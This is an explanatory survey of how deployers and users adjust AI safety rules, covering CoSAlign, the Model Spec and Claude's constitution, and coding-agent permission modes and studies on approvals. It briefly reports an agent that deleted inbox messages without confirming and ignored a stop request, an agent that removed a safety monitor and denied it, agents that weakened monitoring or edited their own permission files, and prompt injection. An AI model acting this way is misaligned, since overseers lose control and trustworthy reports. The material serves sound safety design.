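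The company that provides a language model has usually trained it to refuse whatever the company considers unsafe, so every deployer gets the same refusals. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) argue in *Controllable Safety Alignment* that no single standard suits everybody. Video game writers need violent dialogue, people who run harassment training need examples of discriminatory language, and a publisher in a country that bans alcohol may want stories without it. Retraining the model for each of them would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues train it once to follow whichever written safety rules it receives.

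### The written safety configuration

A safety configuration, placed at the front of the system prompt, describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not produce. In one example, a game company allows slurs, threats, graphic fights, blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. The language model takes this rule as written, but to put it in AOPL, the norm language of the planners, someone would have to define each kind of content for the solver.

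Editing the configuration changes the norms but not how much weight the model gives them. If the game company deletes the exception that forbids describing severed limbs, a model that describes one is complying with the edited norms.

Zhang and colleagues would accept configurations only from authorised users, such as safety experts at the game company. The provider reviews each configuration, changes it if necessary, and returns an interface with the approved text built in. Other users work through that interface and never supply a configuration, because a model trained to follow any configuration would also follow a malicious one. The provider could impose a hard limit during the review by refusing to approve certain permissions for anyone.

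### Training on many configurations

The training method, CoSAlign, resembles Alcaraz's taxi, which learned to respond to switches for its norms because their settings varied during training. A text can take far more forms than a switch, however, so the model needs many examples in which the same request deserves different answers under different configurations. Zhang and colleagues produced them as follows:

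1. They collected about 40,000 prompts, some risky and some harmless, and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations.
2. They defined a training configuration as a set of allowed categories, with the rest forbidden. Eight categories give 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, and ten hand-written templates turn these into 2,560 different texts.
3. They paired each prompt with four configurations. One allowed no risks, one allowed only some of the prompt's risks, one allowed all of them, and one allowed other risks while forbidding at least one of the prompt's.
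4. They had OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and a version of it retrained to refuse much less often, write several responses to each pair.
5. They used language models as judges to identify the risks in each response and check whether it addressed the prompt. Each response then received an error score: a small error α for every allowed risk it contained, a large error β for every forbidden one, and a medium error γ if it didn't address the prompt.
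6. They formed preference pairs. The preferred response contains no forbidden risk, and the rejected one has a higher error score.

Suppose a configuration allows violence but forbids hateful content, and the prompt asks for a fight between two gangs. A violent scene without hateful content gets a penalty of α, a refusal gets γ, and a violent scene full of hateful insults gets α + β. The first response ranks highest, followed by the refusal and then the hateful scene. A scene that met the request without any violence would rank above all three, because even an allowed risk adds α to the penalty. The model therefore learns to include allowed risks only when the request calls for them.

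This produced 122,000 preference pairs. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the preferred responses. In the second, called direct preference optimization, it learned to make each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

### Scoring helpfulness and compliance together

A model could comply with any configuration by refusing every request, so the measure, CoSA-Score, also includes helpfulness. Each response gets a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a compliance score f, which is 1 if the response follows the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. CoSA-Score is the average of h × f. A fully helpful answer scores 1 if it complies and −1 if it breaks the configuration, and a refusal scores 0.

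Zhang and colleagues built two test sets. For CoSApien, professional red-teamers, who test systems by trying to make them misbehave, wrote five detailed configurations, each with 40 prompts, and people graded the responses. CoSAlign-Test has eight configurations made from templates and 3,200 prompts, with GPT-4o as the grader. Three of these configurations involve risks that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content). Both sets include requests that the configuration allows, requests it forbids, and requests it allows only in part.

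They compared CoSAlign with two simpler methods. In-context alignment puts the configuration in an existing model's prompt, with or without a few sample answers, and does not train the model further. In a cascade, a model drafts an answer, a filter checks it against the configuration, and a refusal replaces any draft that fails. The filter can be the same model or, in the "oracle" version, the test's own grader, which therefore catches every breach the test would count.

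| Method | Score, seen | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but non-compliant | Score, unseen | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, five sample answers | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Oracle cascade | 0.306 | 38.3% | 0% | 0.230 | 28.5% | 0% |
| CoSAlign, first stage only | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
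| CoSAlign with the model as its own filter | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

These results are from CoSAlign-Test. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, though the oracle cascade used a version with less safety training than the others. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the configurations' risk categories appeared in CoSAlign's training.

### Where the improvement came from

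CoSAlign scored higher mainly because its model gave many more useful answers, though it also violated the configuration more often than the cautious model in the first row. The second stage of training mattered a great deal, since without it 17.2 percent of the model's answers for seen configurations were helpful but non-compliant.

CoSAlign's score fell on unseen configurations but stayed above the alternatives in the table. Part of the fall probably came from the prompts, since the score also fell for the in-context method, which involves no training on configurations.

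CoSA-Score gives a breach and a helpful, compliant answer equal and opposite weights, and not every deployer would agree with that weighting. On seen configurations, the self-filter removed 2.2 breaches per hundred responses but also 6.5 compliant answers. A deployer who considers a breach more than about three times as bad as losing a useful answer should therefore prefer the filtered version, despite its lower score.

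The human-graded results are better evidence that the model can follow a detailed configuration, because the red-teamers wrote CoSApien's configurations independently of the training templates. CoSAlign scored 0.597 on CoSApien, with 77 percent of answers helpful and compliant and 8 percent helpful but non-compliant. The best in-context result was 0.363, and the oracle cascade reached 0.580. One configuration, for a public prosecutor, allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims. When asked why all the targets were male college students of colour, an in-context model refused, while the CoSAlign model listed possible explanations, starting with a hate crime. Under a publisher's configuration that ruled out alcohol, another in-context model wrote about a bar with cold beer, and the CoSAlign model wrote about one that served juice, coffee and tea.

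Models had the most trouble with mixed requests, such as a prompt that asks for both a duel, which the configuration allows, and a sex scene, which it forbids. CoSApien has only 21 such prompts, so the exact failure rate is uncertain.

Removing a model's habit of refusing was not enough to make it follow configurations. GPT-4o without its safety training followed general instructions almost as well as the original, but about 24 percent of its answers on seen configurations were helpful but non-compliant. As far as Zhang and colleagues could tell, the smaller GPT-4o mini had learned to rank instructions by their source. In-context alignment still lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251, and to 0.222 with five sample answers. This suggests that a model can learn whose instructions take priority without learning to follow a complicated set of instructions.

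### Setting strength with a number

Another approach leaves the rules alone and lets the controller adjust how strongly they affect the model. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) builds on a method that runs two models, one with safety training and one without. Each gives every possible next word a score, and the program mixes the two scores:

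(1 − λ) × score without safety training + λ × score with it

Raising λ makes the answer more like the safety-trained model's. Running two models doubles the computation, so the 2025 design keeps the safety training in a small add-on that shares the main model's computations. The design can also use a classifier to adjust λ to the context, which limits the effect of safety training on harmless requests.

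This number resembles a compliance mode more than a written configuration does, because the controller changes the weight of the rules and not their content. But the controller can't use a single number to allow blood and forbid severed limbs. A game company that lowered λ to get more violent scenes would also loosen everything else the safety training covered.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) uses written configurations during training. A reward model grades a language model's answers so that the language model can learn from the grades. This one grades answers according to a safety configuration it is given, so the provider doesn't need to retrain it when a new hate speech law changes the rules. Its grades also reflect how serious a breach is, whereas CoSA-Score gives mild and grave breaches the same −1. The language model must still be trained on those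 grades, so the method makes it easier for the provider to adapt a model but doesn't give the deployer a setting to change during use.

### What a deployer may change in GPT and Claude

Commercial providers combine rules that they train into the model with instructions from deployers and users. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for its GPT models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models.

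The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI (2025) set out the following levels in the October 2025 edition, using "developer" for what is here called a deployer:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody during a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, plus some defaults | The deployer can explicitly override the defaults |
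| User | The end user, plus some defaults | The deployer or the user can explicitly override the defaults |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | The deployer or the user, explicitly or by implication |

An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level, and at the same level a later instruction replaces an earlier one. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing, like the care robot that stopped when the family and the physician made incompatible demands. Text from web pages, tools and quoted documents has no authority unless someone with authority grants it, so a line on a web page such as "ignore your instructions" can't change the rules.

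The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous edition and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that deployers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

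The limits that nobody can switch off include a ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Users can change some defaults by implication, but others require an explicit request. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is a stronger, user-level default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the request must be explicit so that such changes stay visible.

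Changes to a model's rules are visible to whoever makes them, but not necessarily to everyone affected. A deployer can turn off the objectivity default for its whole service, and users may not know that the deployer has given the model any instructions. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity in this way in ChatGPT, but it said in 2025 that it only encourages deployers to follow the same principle. Similarly, a pedestrian can't see which profile a Tesla driver has chosen.

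The latest edition also changed the rule on controlling and communicating an action's side effects from a root rule to a user-level default, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he obtained an assessment from Claude Opus that users could already do much the same. Some related limits remain, including a root rule that requires the model to treat side effects as real even when its task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

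Claude's constitution relies more on judgment. Anthropic reserves fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours. Fortune (2026) reported that one of these rules is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic reasons that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

*Claude's New Constitution*, a blog post for software engineers, describes what deployers can change within the hard constraints. They can adjust Claude's tone, answer length and handling of explicit content on suitable platforms, or restrict it to one subject such as coding. The post quotes the constitution's instruction to treat a deployer like a relatively, but not unconditionally, trusted employer. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*,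 Shany, a legal scholar, notes that the constitution ranks priorities and generally puts Anthropic's interests before those of deployers and users, but that many parts of it are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules.

A deployer can therefore look up a rule's level in the Model Spec and know whether the deployer's instruction should override it. With Claude, the answer depends more on how the model interprets a principle in the circumstances. This is a difference of degree, because models under OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* are also supposed to use good judgment where instructions don't settle the matter.

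### A hard limit that the model can still break

A planner can discard every plan that breaks a hard limit, but a language model has no such step. It produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. For each piece, it calculates the probability of every possible option from all the text so far, including the deployer's rules, and the program picks one. Editing the rules changes these probabilities. Training like Zhang and colleagues' makes a forbidden answer less likely but not impossible. The error scores α, β and γ are used only during training, not when the finished model writes an answer.

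Deployers cannot turn off a root rule in the Model Spec. The rule should override any conflicting instruction from them, but the model may not obey it. The Model Spec also requires GPT to support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, but training may fail to instil that rule too.

A deployer who needs a firmer limit has to enforce it with software outside the model, such as a filter or a program that blocks certain commands. Filters can still make mistakes. When the CoSAlign model checked its own drafts, 3.0 percent of its answers on configurations seen in training were still helpful but non-compliant, down from 5.2 percent without the check.

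Unlike Tummala and Inclezan's planner, the language model also doesn't list the norms it broke. Someone has to read the answers, or have another model judge them, to get such a record. But the deployer can write more flexible rules. The game company's configuration permits violent content "depending on the game genre, storyline, and target audience", a condition that would be very hard to write for a solver.

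### How reliably models follow written rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against their developers' own published rules. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. Both companies have since released newer models and revised their rules, so the figures don't describe current models. The providers could also have trained their models on the rules tested, whereas a deployer's rules may be new to the model.

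OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong thing. *SpecEval* recounts one case in which OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward, and the model became more sycophantic. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published a set of scenarios for testing how well models follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI reports that its models have followed it more closely over time. Newer models have a slight advantage in that comparison, because the tests use rules written after the older models were released.

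The most direct of these measurements for a deployer's own rules are still those of Zhang and colleagues, whose model gave helpful answers that broke the rules between 5 and 8 percent of the time. They graded answers to separate prompts, and small error rates add up over a long task. If 5.2 percent of answers broke the rules and breaches were independent, 20 answers would include at least one breach about 66 percent of the time. Most services would do better, because ordinary requests are less risky than the test prompts. But breaches may not be independent, since the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one.

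Rules can also be lost in long conversations. OpenAI warned in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest. A rule that the user stated in the first message might then no longer be in the model's input. Agents that work for long periods can also do more damage with a single breach. Constantin notes that a week before the latest Model Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it involved the kind of oversight that the model is supposed to support under the new edition.

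A deployer can easily change a rule partway through a conversation. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, and the model's own previous messages have no authority. But if the deployer only adds the new rule, the old rule and the answers the model wrote under it stay in the text. Glaze and Inclezan's mining program, by contrast, contains only the current mode after a switch. Zhang and colleagues kept each configuration fixed while they tested it, so their results don't show how much the leftover text matters. A deployer can remove that text by starting a new conversation under the new rule, but the model then loses whatever it had worked out about the task unless someone copies that across.

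## Permission modes in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as editing files, running commands and using the internet. Written instructions are part of the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. The program around the model provides firmer control because it can check each proposed action and block it.

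A permission mode is a setting in that program. It determines which actions run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which the program blocks. Users can change it during a session, as the mining robot's controller could change its compliance mode. But while a compliance mode changes how an agent weighs its norms when it plans, a permission mode mostly leaves the model's planning alone and restricts its actions, more like the locked door that keeps a norm-unaware robot out of a burning room.

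### The modes and how users switch them

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

| Mode | What runs without the user's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploring; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Almost everything, unless a second model, the classifier, blocks it |
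| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier |

In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to cycle through the manual, accept edits, plan and auto modes, and a status bar shows the current mode. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect. "Don't ask" never appears in the Shift+Tab cycle, and "bypass permissions" appears only if the user enabled it when starting the session.

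Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to turn auto mode on when it launched. According to Anthropic, by November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. People who have never chosen a mode may therefore have a classifier model reviewing actions in their place. If the user switches modes while the classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required one, and usually asks the user instead.

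OpenAI's Codex separates what an action can reach from when the agent has to ask. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits the files and network connections that a command can use. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access and can write only in the workspace, the folder the user is working in. An approval policy then determines when Codex stops for permission to go further. The main modes combine these settings:

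| Codex mode | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Work inside the workspace; the user decides on requests to go beyond it |
| Approve for me | The same, but a reviewing model decides on eligible requests |
| Full access | No sandbox limits and no approval prompts |

Codex also has a read-only setting, in which it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. OpenAI explains that terminal users switch modes with the `/permissions` command. Desktop users choose from a menu, but OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, tells them to enable the two looser modes in the app's settings first. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu without changing existing chats.

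Users can also write their own Codex profile. The example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent read and write files in a project folder, except those where programmers usually keep passwords.

Google's Gemini CLI has four modes: Default, Auto-edit, Yolo and Plan. The user must confirm most consequential actions in Default, fewer in Auto-edit and hardly any in Yolo. Plan removes the agent's access to the command line. Users can also turn on Model Review, which adds a second model as a reviewer.

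### What a switch changes in practice

The names of the modes are a poor guide to their effects. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and identifies which were possible in each mode and who had to take part. The table shows the results without Model Review. OpenCode is another coding agent, and its Build mode is for ordinary work.

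| Mode | Possible outcomes | Outcomes the agent can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full access | 599 | 599 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |

Switching Codex to full access mainly removes the need for a second participant in 279 outcomes. It adds only two outcomes to the list. In "Approve for me", a model must review the same 279 outcomes.

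OpenCode's Plan mode removes the agent's editing tool but leaves the command line, which the agent can use to edit the same files. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which prevents most of the changes the agent could otherwise make. Claude Code normally blocks edits in plan mode, but not in terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available. In those sessions, Claude is still instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts will go through.

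Chen and colleagues give every outcome equal weight, so the counts measure how widely a mode spreads control, not how much damage an agent could do. They also count what is possible with the user's approval, without accounting for how often users refuse.

### Allow, ask or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe step by step how their program decides whether to allow an action. The program has four modes (read-only, workspace-write, full-access and plan), and every check ends in "allow", "ask" or "deny".

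One of their examples is an agent that handles customers' support tickets. Suppose a customer complains of being charged twice. The agent looks up the customer's profile, searches the help articles and drafts a reply, and then proposes to send it. The program takes the following steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. **Fixed safety checks.** The program denies anything its designers have marked as always unsafe. Sending a reply is not on that list.
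2. **Read-only mode.** If this mode is on, the program denies any action that changes something. The agent is in workspace-write mode, so the check continues.
3. **Restrictions on this task.** The program denies anything that matches one. Suppose there are none.
4. **The company's own rules.** In the example, a rule allows sending a reply if its confidence value is at least 0.9 and denies it otherwise. The agent has given this reply 0.95, so the answer is "allow".
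5. **The rules of the current mode.** The program never gets this far.
6. **The tool's default.** If nothing has matched, the program asks for approval if the tool's developer marked it as needing confirmation, and otherwise allows the action.

The program then sends the reply and records the decision and the result. If the company's rule had returned "ask", an employee would have had to approve the reply first. After a denial, the program sends the model an instruction not to attempt the same thing another way.

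The fixed checks come first, so neither a change of mode nor a company rule can override them. They are hard limits in the same sense as the constraint that protects pedestrians in Tummala and Inclezan's planner. Switching to read-only would stop the reply at step 2. Switching to plan mode would not, even though plan mode is supposed to prevent side effects, because the company's rule would allow the reply at step 4, before the program reached the rules for plan mode. A company that wanted plan mode to block the reply would have to mention the mode in its own rule.

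The confidence rule is also weak because the model supplies the confidence value along with the reply, so a model that always wrote 0.95 could send everything. A safer rule would use a value calculated outside the model. Jin and colleagues present Agentao as a design and do not measure how often its checks are correct.

In Claude Code, a user's deny rules apply in every mode, including "bypass permissions". Anthropic tells developers that the mode is checked before the allow rules, so an allow rule matters only if the mode hasn't already settled whether the action is allowed. A few actions are never approved automatically in any mode, including commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home folder. In a terminal in auto or bypass mode, Claude Code denies such a deletion if the user doesn't approve it within two minutes. In recent versions, however, the person who launches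 Claude Code can turn off this approval prompt in bypass mode by setting a particular variable at launch.

### What an agent does after a refusal

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents an access-control system in which an agent can use a protected resource only if somebody has granted permission. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for July 2026. When the agent makes a request, the program works out which permissions it needs and refuses if any of them haven't been granted. Because a refusal leaves the agent with an unfinished task, the system lets the user choose in advance how the agent should respond.

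Suppose a user asks the agent to find room for a meeting on Tuesday and has given it permission only to read the calendar. Tuesday is full, so the agent tries to delete an event, and the program refuses. The agent's next step depends on the setting:

| Setting | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for permission to change Tuesday's events |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way round, such as a free hour on Wednesday, or asks how to proceed |
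| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission, and the user approves or rejects it |
| YOLO | A language model drafts the permission and puts it into force, and the agent tries again |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure when the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer and YOLO save effort, but an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or document to manipulate the model that drafts the permissions. With Infer, the user can still catch a bad draft, though someone in a hurry might approve access to the whole year when one day would be enough. They say YOLO offers no security beyond a log of the permissions the agent granted itself.

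The setting is part of the agent's system prompt, so a model might ignore it and keep asking for permission when it should look for another way. The refusal doesn't depend on the prompt, so whatever the model does next, the event stays on the calendar until someone, or the system in YOLO mode, adds the permission.

### Tightening at once and loosening through the owner

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that a mode change can take effect immediately if it reduces the agent's authority, but needs the owner's approval through a channel outside the model if it expands that authority. The reasoning behind such a rule is that an unnecessary restriction usually wastes some time, while an unnecessary permission can lead to a deleted database. Yang has not built the system.

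In Claude Code, a project's settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a stranger can't use the settings file in downloaded code to turn off the permission prompts. If an administrator disables auto mode for an organisation, sessions already in that mode leave it when they receive the new setting. In earlier versions, they stayed in auto mode until they ended.

The classifier treats users' messages similarly. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that Claude should not upload its changes, the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the reason for it has passed. Users have to be more specific when they loosen a restriction. For example, "you can force-push" does not lift the block on overwriting a project's shared history, because the user also has to name the branch. The approval then normally covers only that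 one action.

Other features make it very easy to loosen permissions. When Claude Code asks for approval of a command, one of the answers approves it and also switches the whole session to auto mode. The user makes this choice, as Yang's rule requires, but may be thinking only about the command on the screen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object to "always allow" buttons because each click widens what the agent may do and nothing later narrows it.

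Taking authority away can also be harder than expected. If an AC4A user grants access to October and later to the whole year, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the yearly one still covers it. An immediate restriction can do harm if it interrupts an agent halfway through a change to a database, so a program that enforces Yang's rule needs a safe way to stop or undo unfinished work.

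### Why an agent should not write its own settings

If an agent can edit the file that holds its permissions, it can give itself permission to do anything. In "accept edits" mode, Claude can change files in the working folder without asking, and the project's settings are in a subfolder of it. Without further protection, the model could add a rule allowing every command. It might do this without hostile intent, simply to get past a permission prompt and finish a task. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

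Claude Code has a list of protected paths, and an ordinary allow rule in a settings file can't approve changes to them in advance. The list includes the settings themselves and files that other programs run automatically, such as the script a terminal runs when it opens. An agent that could edit that script could add a command that would later run without a permission check.

In auto mode, the classifier decides whether Claude may write to a protected path, while in bypass mode the write goes through. A user can also turn on a setting that stops Claude's file tools from changing settings files in any mode.

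An agent might also get around its permissions by starting another agent with looser ones. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in a helper agent's definition and checks the helper's actions by the same rules as the main agent's. The classifier also blocks attempts to launch an agent that runs without approval or a sandbox, or to operate Claude Code's own interface by sending it keystrokes.

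Yang's design goes further and keeps the permissions, audit records and shutdown mechanism in a separate system that the agent cannot write to. The agent can ask for more authority but cannot grant it to itself. AC4A's YOLO setting removes this separation, and Sharma and Grossman recommend it only for experiments or where a log is enough.

### How people grant permissions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals, most of them academic, for letting users set an agent's permissions. Of these, 12 tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 based their rules on formal methods, and 12 enforced the rules predictably, without relying on a model's judgment. No proposal fully achieved all three aims. AC4A did not fully achieve predictable enforcement because it relies on functions supplied by each application, and those may use AI.

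Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most asked the user for frequent approvals at least some of the time. The main alternative was review by a model, which gave users little insight or control. They found no way to set permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The commercial agents did let users change their permissions over time, a feature largely missing from the academic proposals. Much of the research therefore provides little guidance on how a controller should revise a setting once the agent is at work.

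For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners decided what to let an agent do based on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running, and their familiarity with it. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Many understood an agent mainly through visible signs such as its output and logs, and were less sure what it did in the background.

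Salerno and colleagues also point out that when a user rejects a command with a plain "no", the agent can't tell whether the user objects to that command or to the agent's whole approach. An agent that misunderstands may look for another way to do what the user wanted to prevent.

Yan ran an experiment to compare ways of granting permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The participants used one of three designs:

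- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant.
- **Written rules:** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

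Participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach:

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

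After adjusting for the order of the actions and differences between them, Yan found that written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The main reason was that most of the participants' rules left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under written rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. Setting private information to "never" would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions and none of the required ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

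It is less clear why participants approved so much when prompted. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more willing to approve. But this can't explain the overall result, because the percentage of overreach blocked includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made participants feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't ask them why they approved.

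Recruitment also complicates the comparison, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but then added more to the written-rules group alone. Among the original participants, written rules did slightly worse still, at 25 points below approving each action, but only 16 of them had written rules.

Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88 percent approved that call, and many may have been glad of it. Participants also had no real money or messages to lose. The study is therefore better evidence that "ask" rules leave decisions open than that written rules make people less safe.

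### Approval fatigue and automated review

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agents they examined asked for approval while working. They say a single request to reorganise code can produce dozens of prompts, and argue that users then start approving without reading. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software could notice repeated approvals and offer to turn them into a standing rule. The user would have to confirm the rule, but someone too tired to read the prompts might also confirm the rule without reading it.

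Yan's experiment was too short to test for fatigue. Participants who approved each action spent about eight seconds on each of 18 prompts, and they blocked the most overreach. A programmer who works with an agent all day sees far more prompts and may review the later ones less carefully.

Automated review removes most of these prompts, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues argue that a user's request is often too vague for a model to judge whether an action fits it, and that hostile text that misleads the agent could also mislead its reviewer. As of April 2026, they had found no commercial system that relied on a model to check every action against the user's request. By default, Claude Code's auto mode now does something close to this for commands and network access.

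When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, Anthropic tries to protect the classifier from hidden text by withholding the contents of files and web pages. The classifier still receives the user's messages and most of the actions Claude proposes, and hidden text could influence those actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

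In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three of the 11 required actions. The participants then approved almost half of the overreach. If the program had blocked all ten referred actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach but also the three required actions. One model's decisions on 18 actions are little evidence of how well automated review works in general, but they show that the choice between blocking and asking can matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy.

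When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason so that Claude can try something else. A user who wants the action anyway can approve it from a list of recent blocks, which takes more deliberate effort than answering a prompt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This keeps a mistaken classifier from holding up the work indefinitely, but an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions will eventually get an answer from a person, who may be tired of prompts.

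## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, a person has some control over how an agent treats its rules. The two tables compare what that person can change and what happens as a result.

| Case | How the norms are represented | What the setting changes | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOID and N-2APL | Logical rules, or messages that carry a sanction | The order of motives, or the ranking of goals and sanctions | The programmer |
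| APIA | AOPL statements | Which norms the agent may waive, and when | The controller |
| Planners with ranked measures or penalties | AOPL statements, in one design with penalty points | Whether compliance comes before length or time | The controller |
| Mining robot | AOPL statements | The ranking of plans, and the norms on risk | The controller |
| Alcaraz's taxi | Habits learned in training, with a switch for each norm | Whether a norm is on, off or open to exceptions | The controller |
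| Tesla's driver assistance | Not public | Speed and lane changes | The driver |
| Language models | Sentences in the prompt, plus training | The rules themselves | The deployer, and the user within limits |
| Coding agents | Rules in the program around the model | Which actions run, wait for approval or fail | The user or an administrator |

| Case | When a change takes effect | How past actions count | What no setting can unlock |
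|---|---|---|---|
| BOID and N-2APL | At the next start | Not reassessed | No such limit |
| APIA | At the next start | As compliant | No such limit |
| Planners with ranked measures or penalties | At the next start | Does not arise, because the program plans the whole task at once | In the penalty design, driving through pedestrians or past a school bus |
| Mining robot | At the step the controller chose | By the mode in force at the time | No such limit |
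| Alcaraz's taxi | At the next action | Not reassessed | Norms whose switch the designers withheld |
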